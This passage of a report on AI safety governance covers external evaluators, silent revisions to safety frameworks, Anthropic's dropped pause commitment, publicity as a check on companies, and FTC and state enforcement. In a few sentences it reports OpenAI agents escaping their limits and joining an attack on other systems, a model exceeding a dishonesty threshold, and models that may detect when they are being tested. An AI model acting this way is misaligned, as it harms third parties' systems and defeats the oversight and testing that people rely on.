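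| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six weeks, with selected models and tests of their alignment | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's new work at OpenAI starts with a single large training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed. Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators are on short pilots, cannot read the company's internal chat and can talk only to some of its staff. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For anyone trying to hold OpenAI to its safety goals, that is the most serious gap. An evaluator could find a dangerous flaw in a model without ever asking whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

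OpenAI says the agreements help meet its commitments under the White House accord, and they may well satisfy the accord's loose auditor clause. It also calls them a first phase and says longer embedded engagements will follow. By late November, Anthropic had given one evaluator roughly the access that Amodei had promised, but OpenAI had not yet given anyone that access.

### Government testers

Government bodies test models too, but most depend on developers' goodwill. The UK's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has tested some models before their release and publishes reports on what it finds. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), it has no legal power to demand access, require changes to a model or block a release. No rule requires it to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access. For instance, the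 public learned from the press that developers had fallen short of the Bletchley promise.

Developers had similar discretion in the United States. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, chose Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers could have Scale test their models and then decide whether to share the results with the institute. Developers could therefore withhold bad results from the government.

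Even with full access, testing has limits. Rost notes that a test can show that a model has a dangerous capability but can't prove that it lacks one, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested. A government test that finds a dangerous capability is therefore stronger evidence that a company has crossed its threshold than a clean result is that the company has stayed below it.

### Changes that a company's account leaves out

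A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Safety frameworks are long, and most readers rely on the company's summary of what is new. If the summary omits a material change, that change is a silent revision. An auditor who then works from the current text will treat the weaker promise as the standard.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often this happens. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with each company's changelogs and announcements. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven developers and traced 710 instances of commitments across them.

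A change counts as material if it affects at least one of the following:

- what the commitment covers
- what triggers it
- who must act
- how strongly it binds the company
- what the company will disclose
- what must happen after a given result

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account mentions the commitment or its general type but leaves out the direction or substance, the change is partly announced. If the account doesn't identify the change even in general terms, it is silent. The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient version:

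> Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
>
> Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company makes ten material changes. It describes four of them clearly in its changelog. For three others, which concern how often it tests its models, it writes only that it "revised the testing schedule". It omits the last three. The strict rate is (3 + 3) ÷ 10, or 60%, and the lenient rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

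Eight of the twelve pairs came with a company account of the changes. The other four were all revisions by xAI, which published none. The eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. About a third were silent only on the strict reading, and for those a reader would have known roughly where to look but not what had changed.

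Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the 306 traced changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share falls to just under half if the 173 commitments that companies added are included. On the strict reading, companies made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%. Companies therefore seem to leave weakenings unmentioned about as often as strengthenings, but to describe weakenings more vaguely.

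Google DeepMind made the wording of one of its thresholds vaguer, while its announcement described the company's capability definitions as "sharpened". The threshold had referred to AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020–2024. The next version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates". OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling external research and government access to its models, leaving only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this. By June 2026, xAI had replaced its honesty threshold, which the Midas Project had accused it of breaching, with a general statement about acceptable risk, without explanation.

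Some companies say openly when they weaken their safety commitments. Meta stated in its changelog that it had changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

These figures have important limits. Anthropic's Claude, a language model, did the first round of coding. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other human coded the changes independently. The second coders, other versions of Claude, agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material, but agreement on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate is especially sensitive to such judgments. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate hardly changed.

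When Zhu counted changed sections of a framework instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The study has no comparison with other industries, so it cannot show whether AI companies are unusually quiet about such changes. Zhu also draws no conclusion about motive, since the people who write a changelog may not notice every change that matters.

A marked-up copy showing every edit, often called a redline, would fix most of the problem with little effort. Zhu traced one small Anthropic revision that had a redline and found that it marked all five material changes, while the company's written summaries left two unclear or unmentioned. With a redline, outsiders still have to work out which edits matter, but they don't have to find them first. EU and Californian rules require companies to explain revisions but not to list every change.

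### A change made in the open

Anthropic itself announced its most important change of 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

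In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but such uncertain evidence persuaded few of them. Some of the safeguards it would need for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers could take the lead.

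In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, says he believes the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's assessments of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown, so staff had a strong incentive to find that it had not. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions as a result, according to Gallagher, but he expected the pressure to grow.

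Anthropic replaced the pause with regular risk reports and a roadmap of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" safety goals, and it grades its own progress toward those goals. It kept its existing safeguards.

Gallagher sees the change as evidence that companies will drop voluntary promises when they become inconvenient, as critics had predicted in 2024. On this view, the old policy's requirements were sound, and the policy failed because they applied only to Anthropic. Williams and Freund worry that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have drawn intense scrutiny, whereas admitting to a high risk in a risk report and defending the release anyway probably won't. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They argue that if the real obstacle is that no company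 can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

Williams and Freund came to view the revision more favourably than they had at first. They had always doubted that Anthropic would actually pause, and a footnote in the old policy already let it lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them, so they preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it was unlikely to keep. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that outsiders had been relying on a promise that was weaker than it looked. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

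Anthropic lists redlines for the versions just before and after version 3.0, but none for 3.0 itself, its largest revision. Zhu found that 58 of the revision's 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. Those 27 include the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

But Anthropic publicly explained the main change at length, and the press reported it under headlines such as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Critics could object but had no power to block the new policy, and Anthropic was willing to accept the criticism.

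## What publicity costs a company that breaks its word

Critics could object when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but objections do a company little harm unless somebody acts on them. An AI company has no voters to punish it, but six other audiences might.

| Audience | How it can punish a company | What may stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Switch to another product | They cannot tell which company is safer, or the safer product is worse |
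| Staff | Resign, turn down a job offer or press managers for change | Their pay depends on the company's success, or other employers behave no better |
| Investors | Sell their stake or refuse new money | They do not expect the breach to reduce profits |
| Insurers | Raise premiums or refuse cover | They have too few past claims to price the risk |
| Business partners | End a contract or add conditions | They depend on the company's models |
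| Rivals | Advertise a better record | They have broken similar promises |

An audience can punish a company only if it notices the breach, understands how the company compares with others, and has a better alternative. In an invented example, a company earns $10 billion a year. Customers who provide 40% of that revenue hear about a breach, a quarter of them understand it well enough to mind, and one in ten of those has a good alternative. If they all leave, the company loses 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 1%, of its revenue, which is $100 million. A clear public comparison that doubled the share who understood the breach would double the loss. But if every rival had broken the same promise, nobody would have a better alternative, and the company would lose no revenue regardless of press coverage.

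Customers are probably the least reliable of these audiences. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui 2005) contrasts food labels with pollution reports. A label tells shoppers about something they are about to eat, whereas a factory's emissions usually make no difference to the product it sells. A broken AI safety promise is often more like the emissions. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails gets the same emails even if the developer skipped a promised test of whether the model can help with biological weapons.

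In a nine-country survey that the British government released in October 2023 with *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, most respondents in every country wanted independent experts to test powerful AI. Support ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. But answering a survey requires no sacrifice, so these figures are better evidence of what voters might accept from a government than of what customers will do.

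### An audience with leverage

The strongest evidence that publicity can change companies' conduct comes from American workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety law, can inspect only a tiny share of workplaces each year. In 2009 it adopted a common rule for publicizing the worst offenders, under which it sent a press release to local newspapers and trade publications about the violations behind any penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, that resulted from an inspection.

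Matthew Johnson, an economist at Duke University, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. If safety then improves more at workplaces near the first, publicity is the likely reason. OSHA had not announced the cutoff outside the agency, so employers were unlikely to be trying to keep their fines just below it.

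In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2017) found that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, a fall of 73%. Serious accidents there also became less common. By comparison, earlier research found that an inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%.

In his 2020 study, Johnson estimated that one press release deterred as many violations as 210 inspections, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). His 2017 draft had given a conservative figure of at least 40. The estimate is less direct than the 73% fall and depends on how many nearby workplaces are assumed to benefit. In Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, Johnson acknowledged that it required some assumptions and described a calculation based on about 311 inspections of other workplaces in the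 same industry within 31 miles.

Workplaces improved only in areas where unions were strong. If managers had merely been embarrassed or had expected more inspections, workplaces elsewhere would presumably have improved too. Johnson argues that workers used the bad news to demand safer conditions or higher pay, and that employers made changes to avoid those demands. OSHA may still account for some of the effect, since a worker's complaint can trigger an inspection and organised workers may complain more readily.

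For AI companies, the nearest equivalent is probably their technical staff. They understand the risks, other developers want to hire them, and a company that loses many of them may fall behind. But a researcher who resigns alone has less leverage than a union that can bargain for everyone. Employers also could not easily dismiss OSHA's press releases as a matter of interpretation, because the releases described violations of the law that a government inspector had found and penalized. Reports of broken AI promises usually lack that backing.

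### A comparison people can use

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene in the window. Few disclosures are easier to use, because customers see the grade just before deciding whether to eat there and can often walk to another restaurant.

Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* found that hygiene scores rose and that demand became sensitive to differences in hygiene. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003. Other things being equal, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Restaurants with a C therefore lost little revenue even with the grade on the door, though they missed the gains an A would have brought.

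Jin and Leslie's best-known result was a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness, but a later check did not support it. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced the grades. Illness was therefore unusually high before the grades and would have fallen anyway. When they applied the same method to other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

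There is evidence that restaurants earned better grades, but no reliable evidence that fewer people fell ill. Publicity gives a company a reason to improve what the public can see, which may be only loosely connected to safety. An AI company could likewise publish a longer safety report without making its model any less dangerous.

AI customers don't have even a crude letter grade when they choose a product. Researchers have scored developers on their White House commitments, but a buyer would have to find the study and know how to read its scores. Large business customers are better placed than individuals to check a developer's record, because they can ask for test results before signing a contract. They may also have more reason to ask. A bank that plans to give an AI agent access to its systems has a direct interest in whether such agents break into other people's systems.

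### Disclosure that a regulator can use

Since 1987 federal law has required many American factories to report their releases of listed toxic substances to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. The law set no limits on these releases, but the reported amount fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and many people credited public disclosure.

Some researchers thought the pressure came from investors. According to Bui, several studies found that the share prices of heavily polluting companies did unusually badly when the government released the data. But these studies treated each company's share price as separate evidence, even though the data for all of them came out on the same day, when other news could have moved many of the shares together. When Bui corrected for this in a study of petroleum companies, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

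Bui also found that refineries had become much cleaner, largely because the equipment and practices they used to meet ordinary regulations on other air pollutants reduced toxic ones too. Refineries also released less toxic pollution per unit of output in states with stricter rules on toxics, such as statewide reduction goals. Bui's best guess was that where disclosure helped, it was mainly because state and local governments used the data to regulate. The study shows how easily publicity can get the credit for a change that regulation produced, but it can't show how much disclosure achieved overall, because it covers only one industry and nobody had tracked toxic releases before 1987.

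The chemical industry tried to improve without a regulator. After a 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, opinion turned against chemical companies in general. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so each had reason to worry about the others' conduct. In 1989 the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

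Responsible Care had much in common with AI safety frameworks. It contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, with no outside verification required. The association relied largely on embarrassment among peers, including at meetings where executives could see which companies were lagging. It had expelled nobody for failing to meet the requirements.

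King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care worked. They used the Toxics Release Inventory to follow 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared facilities of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to be members. In the simpler statistical models, members also improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so Responsible Care may not have caused the slower improvement, but none of the models showed members improving faster.

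The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the programme would have looked like a success without the non-members for comparison. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have been a smokescreen that gave poor performers the same public credentials as good ones. They acknowledge that members may instead have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more fully.

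They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body which other research credits with making American nuclear plants safer. The institute twice gave its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so the regulator may not explain the whole difference. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from nongovernmental organisations or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

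Publicity therefore seems to work best when outsiders can trust and compare the information, the people who receive it have some leverage over the company, and a regulator is ready to use it. The law supplied much of this in the cases where conduct improved. It required factories to report their releases and restaurants to display their grades, and it gave OSHA the power to inspect and fine. AI safety promises mostly resemble Responsible Care, which was the only one of the four that companies ran voluntarily and had the weakest results.

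### What public pressure has won from AI companies

Public requests have been good at getting AI companies to publish documents. Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to set out their safety policies in nine areas. LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023) reported on 27 October, days before the summit, that six had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A later government statement to the UK Parliament added Inflection.

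Donelan had no power to compel an answer, but the request was well designed. It named its recipients, asked them all about the same topics and had a prominent summit as its deadline, so a company that stayed silent would have stood out. The common format also made the answers easier to compare. Fifteen researchers scored each company's policies against 42 practices that the government had recommended, in a project published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. But publishing a policy takes little effort, and a company might have been glad of the chance to describe its work favourably, so the episode is weak evidence that companies will do something expensive when an official asks.

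The Seoul commitments were slightly more demanding, since each signatory had to write a safety framework by February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that 11 of the 20 eventual signatories had published one, counting a draft from xAI, and seven had published nothing. Of the other two, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The list is undated, so it may not match what had been published by the deadline. Nvidia was among the seven but not among the six companies that Stelling and colleagues named later in 2025, so it had apparently published late.

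Not all 11 frameworks were a response to the pledge, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before it. Seven signatories, more than a third, had no framework that METR could list. They came from several countries and types of business, and included three Chinese developers, the American companies Nvidia and Inflection, and France's Mistral, whose government hosted the summit at which the frameworks were due. The risk of an easily visible failure was evidently not enough to make them publish on time.

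Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example of publicity focused on one company. Google and the other Seoul signatories had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and soon made it available to all its free users, but did not publish a model card. When TechCrunch asked why, a Google executive said that the release was "experimental" and that the card would come with the production launch. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had violated its commitments.

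Google published a short card a week later, 22 days after the release, and a 17-page version with details of specific tests on 28 April, according to TIME. The press criticism may have led Google to publish them sooner, though it had already said it would release a card.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The campaign group PauseAI published their open letter four months after the longer card came out, so the letter cannot have prompted the card. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

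The letter did help reveal when Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute access to the model. Google had not answered an earlier media question about whether it had shared the model with governments, but it now told TIME that it had given the institute access only after the public release. The institute's tests therefore could not have informed Google's decision to release the model.

When Google launched Gemini 3 that November, a safety report was available the same day, and The Stack linked to it in its launch coverage. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind applied its framework to the model. The policy Google had described in April could have led to same-day publication even without the parliamentarians' letter, because Google launched Gemini 3 for general use rather than as an experiment.

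A customer who wanted to leave Google over the delay would also have struggled to find a major developer with a clean record. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier one, according to Nolan. OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool came 22 days after the launch, as late as Google's first card. PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that his group was concerned about other companies too and had focused on Google because it was close by. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Critics using this kind of publicity target the company they can most easily embarrass, which may not be the one that behaved worst.

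### Explaining a costly decision

A late report is cheap to fix. Holding back a finished model is not, so OpenAI's decision to delay its newest model in September 2026 would be much stronger evidence for the power of publicity if publicity had caused it. At least four explanations fit:

- OpenAI may have worried about its reputation after a summer of reports about its agents.
- It may have feared legal liability, particularly if the model went on to damage someone else's systems.
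- It may have had a practical security problem, since an agent that escapes its limits could threaten OpenAI's own network as well as other people's.
- Its staff may simply have judged that the model was unsafe to release.

These explanations predict different behaviour in other circumstances. A company that fears bad publicity will act mainly on failures that outsiders know about or soon will. One that fears liability will care most about failures with an identifiable victim who could sue. One that trusts its own safety staff will sometimes delay a model over a problem that no outsider would have discovered. In September 2026 all these explanations predicted a delay, so the delay alone cannot show which is right. Records of the decision would help, as would evidence of how OpenAI treated similar test results before the Hugging Face attack became public.

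The explanations may also have reinforced one another. News coverage can alert victims and prosecutors to a possible case and strengthen the position of employees already arguing for a delay, so publicity could matter a great deal even if no customer left. Officials who want to use publicity should probably think less about shaming a company and more about who inside or outside it could act on the information.

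Sales figures raise a similar problem. Johnson cites research showing that BP's fuel sales and margins fell significantly in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill. Drivers had seen the spill on the news, knew which company was responsible and could easily fill up elsewhere. Testing whether OpenAI's customers punished it in the same way would require comparing its sales with its competitors' in the weeks after 21 July 2026, when it admitted its agents' role in the attack. Its total revenue would be little help, because a fast-growing company can lose customers over a breach and still report record sales.

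Its valuation would be just as hard to interpret. Investors might lower it because the company lost control of its agents, or raise it because they expect agents capable of such an attack to be worth a lot of money soon.

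## How general laws can make a safety promise binding

A company that misleads customers or investors about safety can end up in court, even if they ignore the broken promise. Consumer protection law covers what a company tells its customers, and securities law covers what it tells investors. Charity law limits what an organisation can do with assets it holds for a stated purpose. None of these laws requires a developer to make safety promises.

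### What counts as deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a policy statement that the FTC issued in 1983, a company deceives consumers if its conduct meets three conditions:

1. The company makes a representation, or leaves something out, in a way that is likely to mislead. The representation can be express or implied.
2. It is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably.
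3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or how they use it.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It considers the overall impression a statement gives to an ordinary consumer, "not to a contracts lawyer", according to the law firm Kelley Drye's commentary on the 2023 White House pledges, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*. The FTC has used this approach in hundreds of cases about privacy policies. Most of its privacy cases ended in settlements, however, so judges have tested the approach in fewer cases than that.

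Materiality is probably the hardest condition for an AI safety promise to meet. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material, but a company can try to rebut the presumption. It could argue that most people do not choose a chatbot for its safety tests.

In 2016 the FTC sued Volkswagen for advertising "clean diesel" cars that contained software to cheat emissions tests. The extra pollution mostly harmed people other than the drivers, but many buyers had wanted a cleaner car. AI customers may also care about harm to others, and a developer that advertises its safety to win business will struggle to argue that they don't. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that it believed "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

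### A precise promise and a vague one

In its first safety framework in 2023, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". ASLs, or AI Safety Levels, are the framework's tiers of risk and safeguards. In the White House commitments of the same year, companies made a vaguer promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

| Question | Defining ASL-4 in time | Empowering safety teams |
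|---|---|---|
| Is there a representation? | Yes, an express promise | Yes, but mostly about attitude |
| Could someone show that it was false? | Yes, by checking whether the definition existed when the company reached ASL-3 | Only in an extreme case, such as a company that had disbanded its safety teams |
| What would a reasonable consumer understand? | The company plans its safeguards one level ahead | The company takes safety seriously |
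| Is it material? | Doubtful for individuals, more plausible for a business that compared frameworks before buying | Doubtful, because nearly every developer makes similar claims |

The precise promise is easier to test, but Anthropic changed it before releasing the model that would have tested it. That model, Claude Opus 4, came out in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the framework then in force defined ASL-4 with general capability thresholds but without the "warning sign evaluations" Anthropic had promised in 2023. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

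That reply would probably defeat a deception claim based only on the 2023 sentence. A customer who subscribed in May 2025 could have read the current policy, which no longer contained the promise. The FTC would have a better case if Anthropic had kept repeating the promise elsewhere, such as in its marketing.

### Promises that can change

Most safety frameworks allow the company to revise them, but a company can still deceive people by breaking a promise before changing it. When xAI released a coding model that appeared to exceed its framework's limit on dishonesty, that limit was still in force, so the right to revise it later would not have been a defence.

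A company that openly changes its safety promise is much harder to challenge. A promise about the future is deceptive if the company never intended to keep it, but a sincere promise doesn't become false because the company later changes its mind. Customers may have a stronger complaint if they have already given something up because they relied on the promise. In 2004 Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, settled an FTC case over loosening its privacy policy and then applying the new terms to data it had collected under the old ones. An AI customer who pays monthly can usually leave when a policy changes, but one who has signed a three-year contract may be in a position closer to that of Gateway's customers.

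Exceptions in small print are riskier for a company. The FTC has long held that fine print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline. A regulator could have asked whether ordinary readers of Anthropic's old promise to pause understood how much its footnote about competitors weakened it. The announcement of a revision is also a representation. A company that says it has "sharpened" a threshold when it has removed the number may mislead people about the change, even though it was free to make that change.

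### Pledges made to a government

A pledge to a president or minister may not count as a statement to consumers. The law firm Kelley Drye argues that the 2023 commitments do count, because executives affirmed them publicly at the White House and some of the companies then posted them on their own websites. The firm compares them to Privacy Shield, a programme under which American companies promised to handle Europeans' data properly. The FTC brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Privacy Shield or its predecessor.

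The comparison helps most where a company repeats its pledge to the public. The Privacy Shield cases were typically about what companies had told visitors to their websites, and a confidential letter to an official would be different. Anthropic has a public page, last updated in July 2026, on how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, and would struggle to argue that this page is meant only for governments. But the wording combines the claim that the company is meeting a commitment, which could be false today, with the claim that it is working towards one, which is nearly impossible to disprove.

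The companies that signed the 2026 White House accord promised to hire external auditors. A company that told customers it complied without having hired one would be making a false factual claim. If it said nothing to customers and missed the deadline, the FTC would have to argue that signing the accord had itself misled customers.

### From a demand for documents to a penalty

An FTC case usually moves through four stages:

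1. The agency sends a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony. If the company refuses, the FTC needs a court order to enforce it.
2. If the commissioners have reason to believe that the company broke the law, they can vote to issue a complaint.
3. The company fights the complaint or, more often, settles it through a consent order. It typically admits nothing but accepts conditions that often last 20 years.
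4. If the company later violates the order, the government can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. With millions of customers, the theoretical maximum can be enormous.

The FTC generally cannot obtain civil penalties for a first deceptive statement. The main exceptions are for companies that break a specific FTC rule or that have received formal notice that the FTC has already found the same practice unlawful. The FTC used to recover money for consumers by going directly to federal court, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision the agency relied on did not allow this. The agency can still seek refunds after winning an administrative case, if it shows that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

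Facebook's case shows how the stages fit together. The company had told users they could limit some information to their friends, but the FTC alleged that apps their friends used could obtain it anyway. In a settlement order that became final in 2012, Facebook agreed not to misrepresent its privacy practices and to have outside assessments every two years for 20 years. It paid no fine. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order by again deceiving users about their control over their data, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue.

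The first case against an AI developer would therefore matter mainly because of the consent order. The company can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes, but it can change the order only if the FTC or a court agrees. If OpenAI or Anthropic agreed to an order that repeated its main safety promises, breaking one could cost it billions.

But the order may come too late. Seven years passed between Facebook's order and its penalty, and a developer might release dozens of models in that time. Outside assessments can also miss problems. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC judged Facebook's privacy controls effective, less than a year before the Cambridge Analytica scandal revealed how a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of users.

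The order must also be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to run a "reasonably designed" data-security programme, because the order did not specify clearly enough what the company had to do. An order to develop AI "responsibly" would probably also be too vague.

### The FTC investigation

The FTC was at the first of these stages when it confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies. Two weeks later it sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget reported that it also asked for marketing materials and planned to seek testimony from top executives. Other organisations would receive subpoenas later, according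 to CBS News.

The request for marketing materials fits a deception case because it lets the FTC compare what the companies told customers to expect with what the incident records show happened. If OpenAI had advertised its agents as reliably staying within their limits while its own records showed repeated escapes, the FTC would have evidence of both the claim and the conduct that contradicted it. A civil investigative demand is a way to look for such a mismatch, and issuing one does not mean that the FTC has found it.

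The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to a White House task force on AI that seems more concerned with American industry leadership than with regulation, according to Engadget. This may make the companies doubt that the agency will file a complaint, even if it investigates thoroughly.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI without waiting for the FTC. Each filed separately in their own state's courts, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said of federal legislation, "We are not going to hold our breath." Florida had already sued in June, which may be why some accounts count nine states.

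Before the suits, in December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others to demand stronger safeguards and more testing of chatbots (ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*).

Most of the allegations concern ChatGPT's effects on users, especially children. The states say it has encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions and given dangerous medical advice. Other claims are closer to the promises in safety frameworks. The states allege that OpenAI misled users into thinking it had tested ChatGPT adequately while weakening safeguards to raise revenue, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. One complaint describes rogue OpenAI models as "cyberhacking agents". Arizona argues that OpenAI abandoned its public-interest mission by putting commercial priorities ahead of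 safety, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said a review of its misaligned models had found nothing comparable to the July attack. The states have not proved their allegations in court.

State consumer protection laws give attorneys general almost the same power over deception as the FTC has. Many of these laws also allow civil penalties for a first violation, which makes the states a more immediate financial threat than the FTC. The eight states are seeking penalties, damages and the profits they say OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

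A court that found OpenAI's statements misleading would probably hesitate to grant that last request. Courts usually order a company to stop making a misleading claim, and judges would have to decide what alignment means before they could enforce such an order. The claims about ChatGPT and children are also much easier to tie to a specific victim than a claim about a skipped test for catastrophic risk. The states could win these cases without establishing that a safety framework is enforceable.

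### OpenAI's mission as a legal duty

Section 5 is of little use for enforcing a mission as broad as making AI benefit humanity. Charity law is more useful because a charity must use its assets for its stated purposes, and state attorneys general can sue if it doesn't.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its nonprofit parent later controlled the company that sells its products. When OpenAI wanted to give investors more conventional shares, the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have gone to court to stop it. They negotiated instead. On 28 October 2025 Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California announced that they would not oppose the restructuring, on terms that included the following:

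- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new public benefit corporation and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays within the nonprofit and can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the corporation's board, though he can observe its meetings.
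- OpenAI must give notice of significant changes to its governance.

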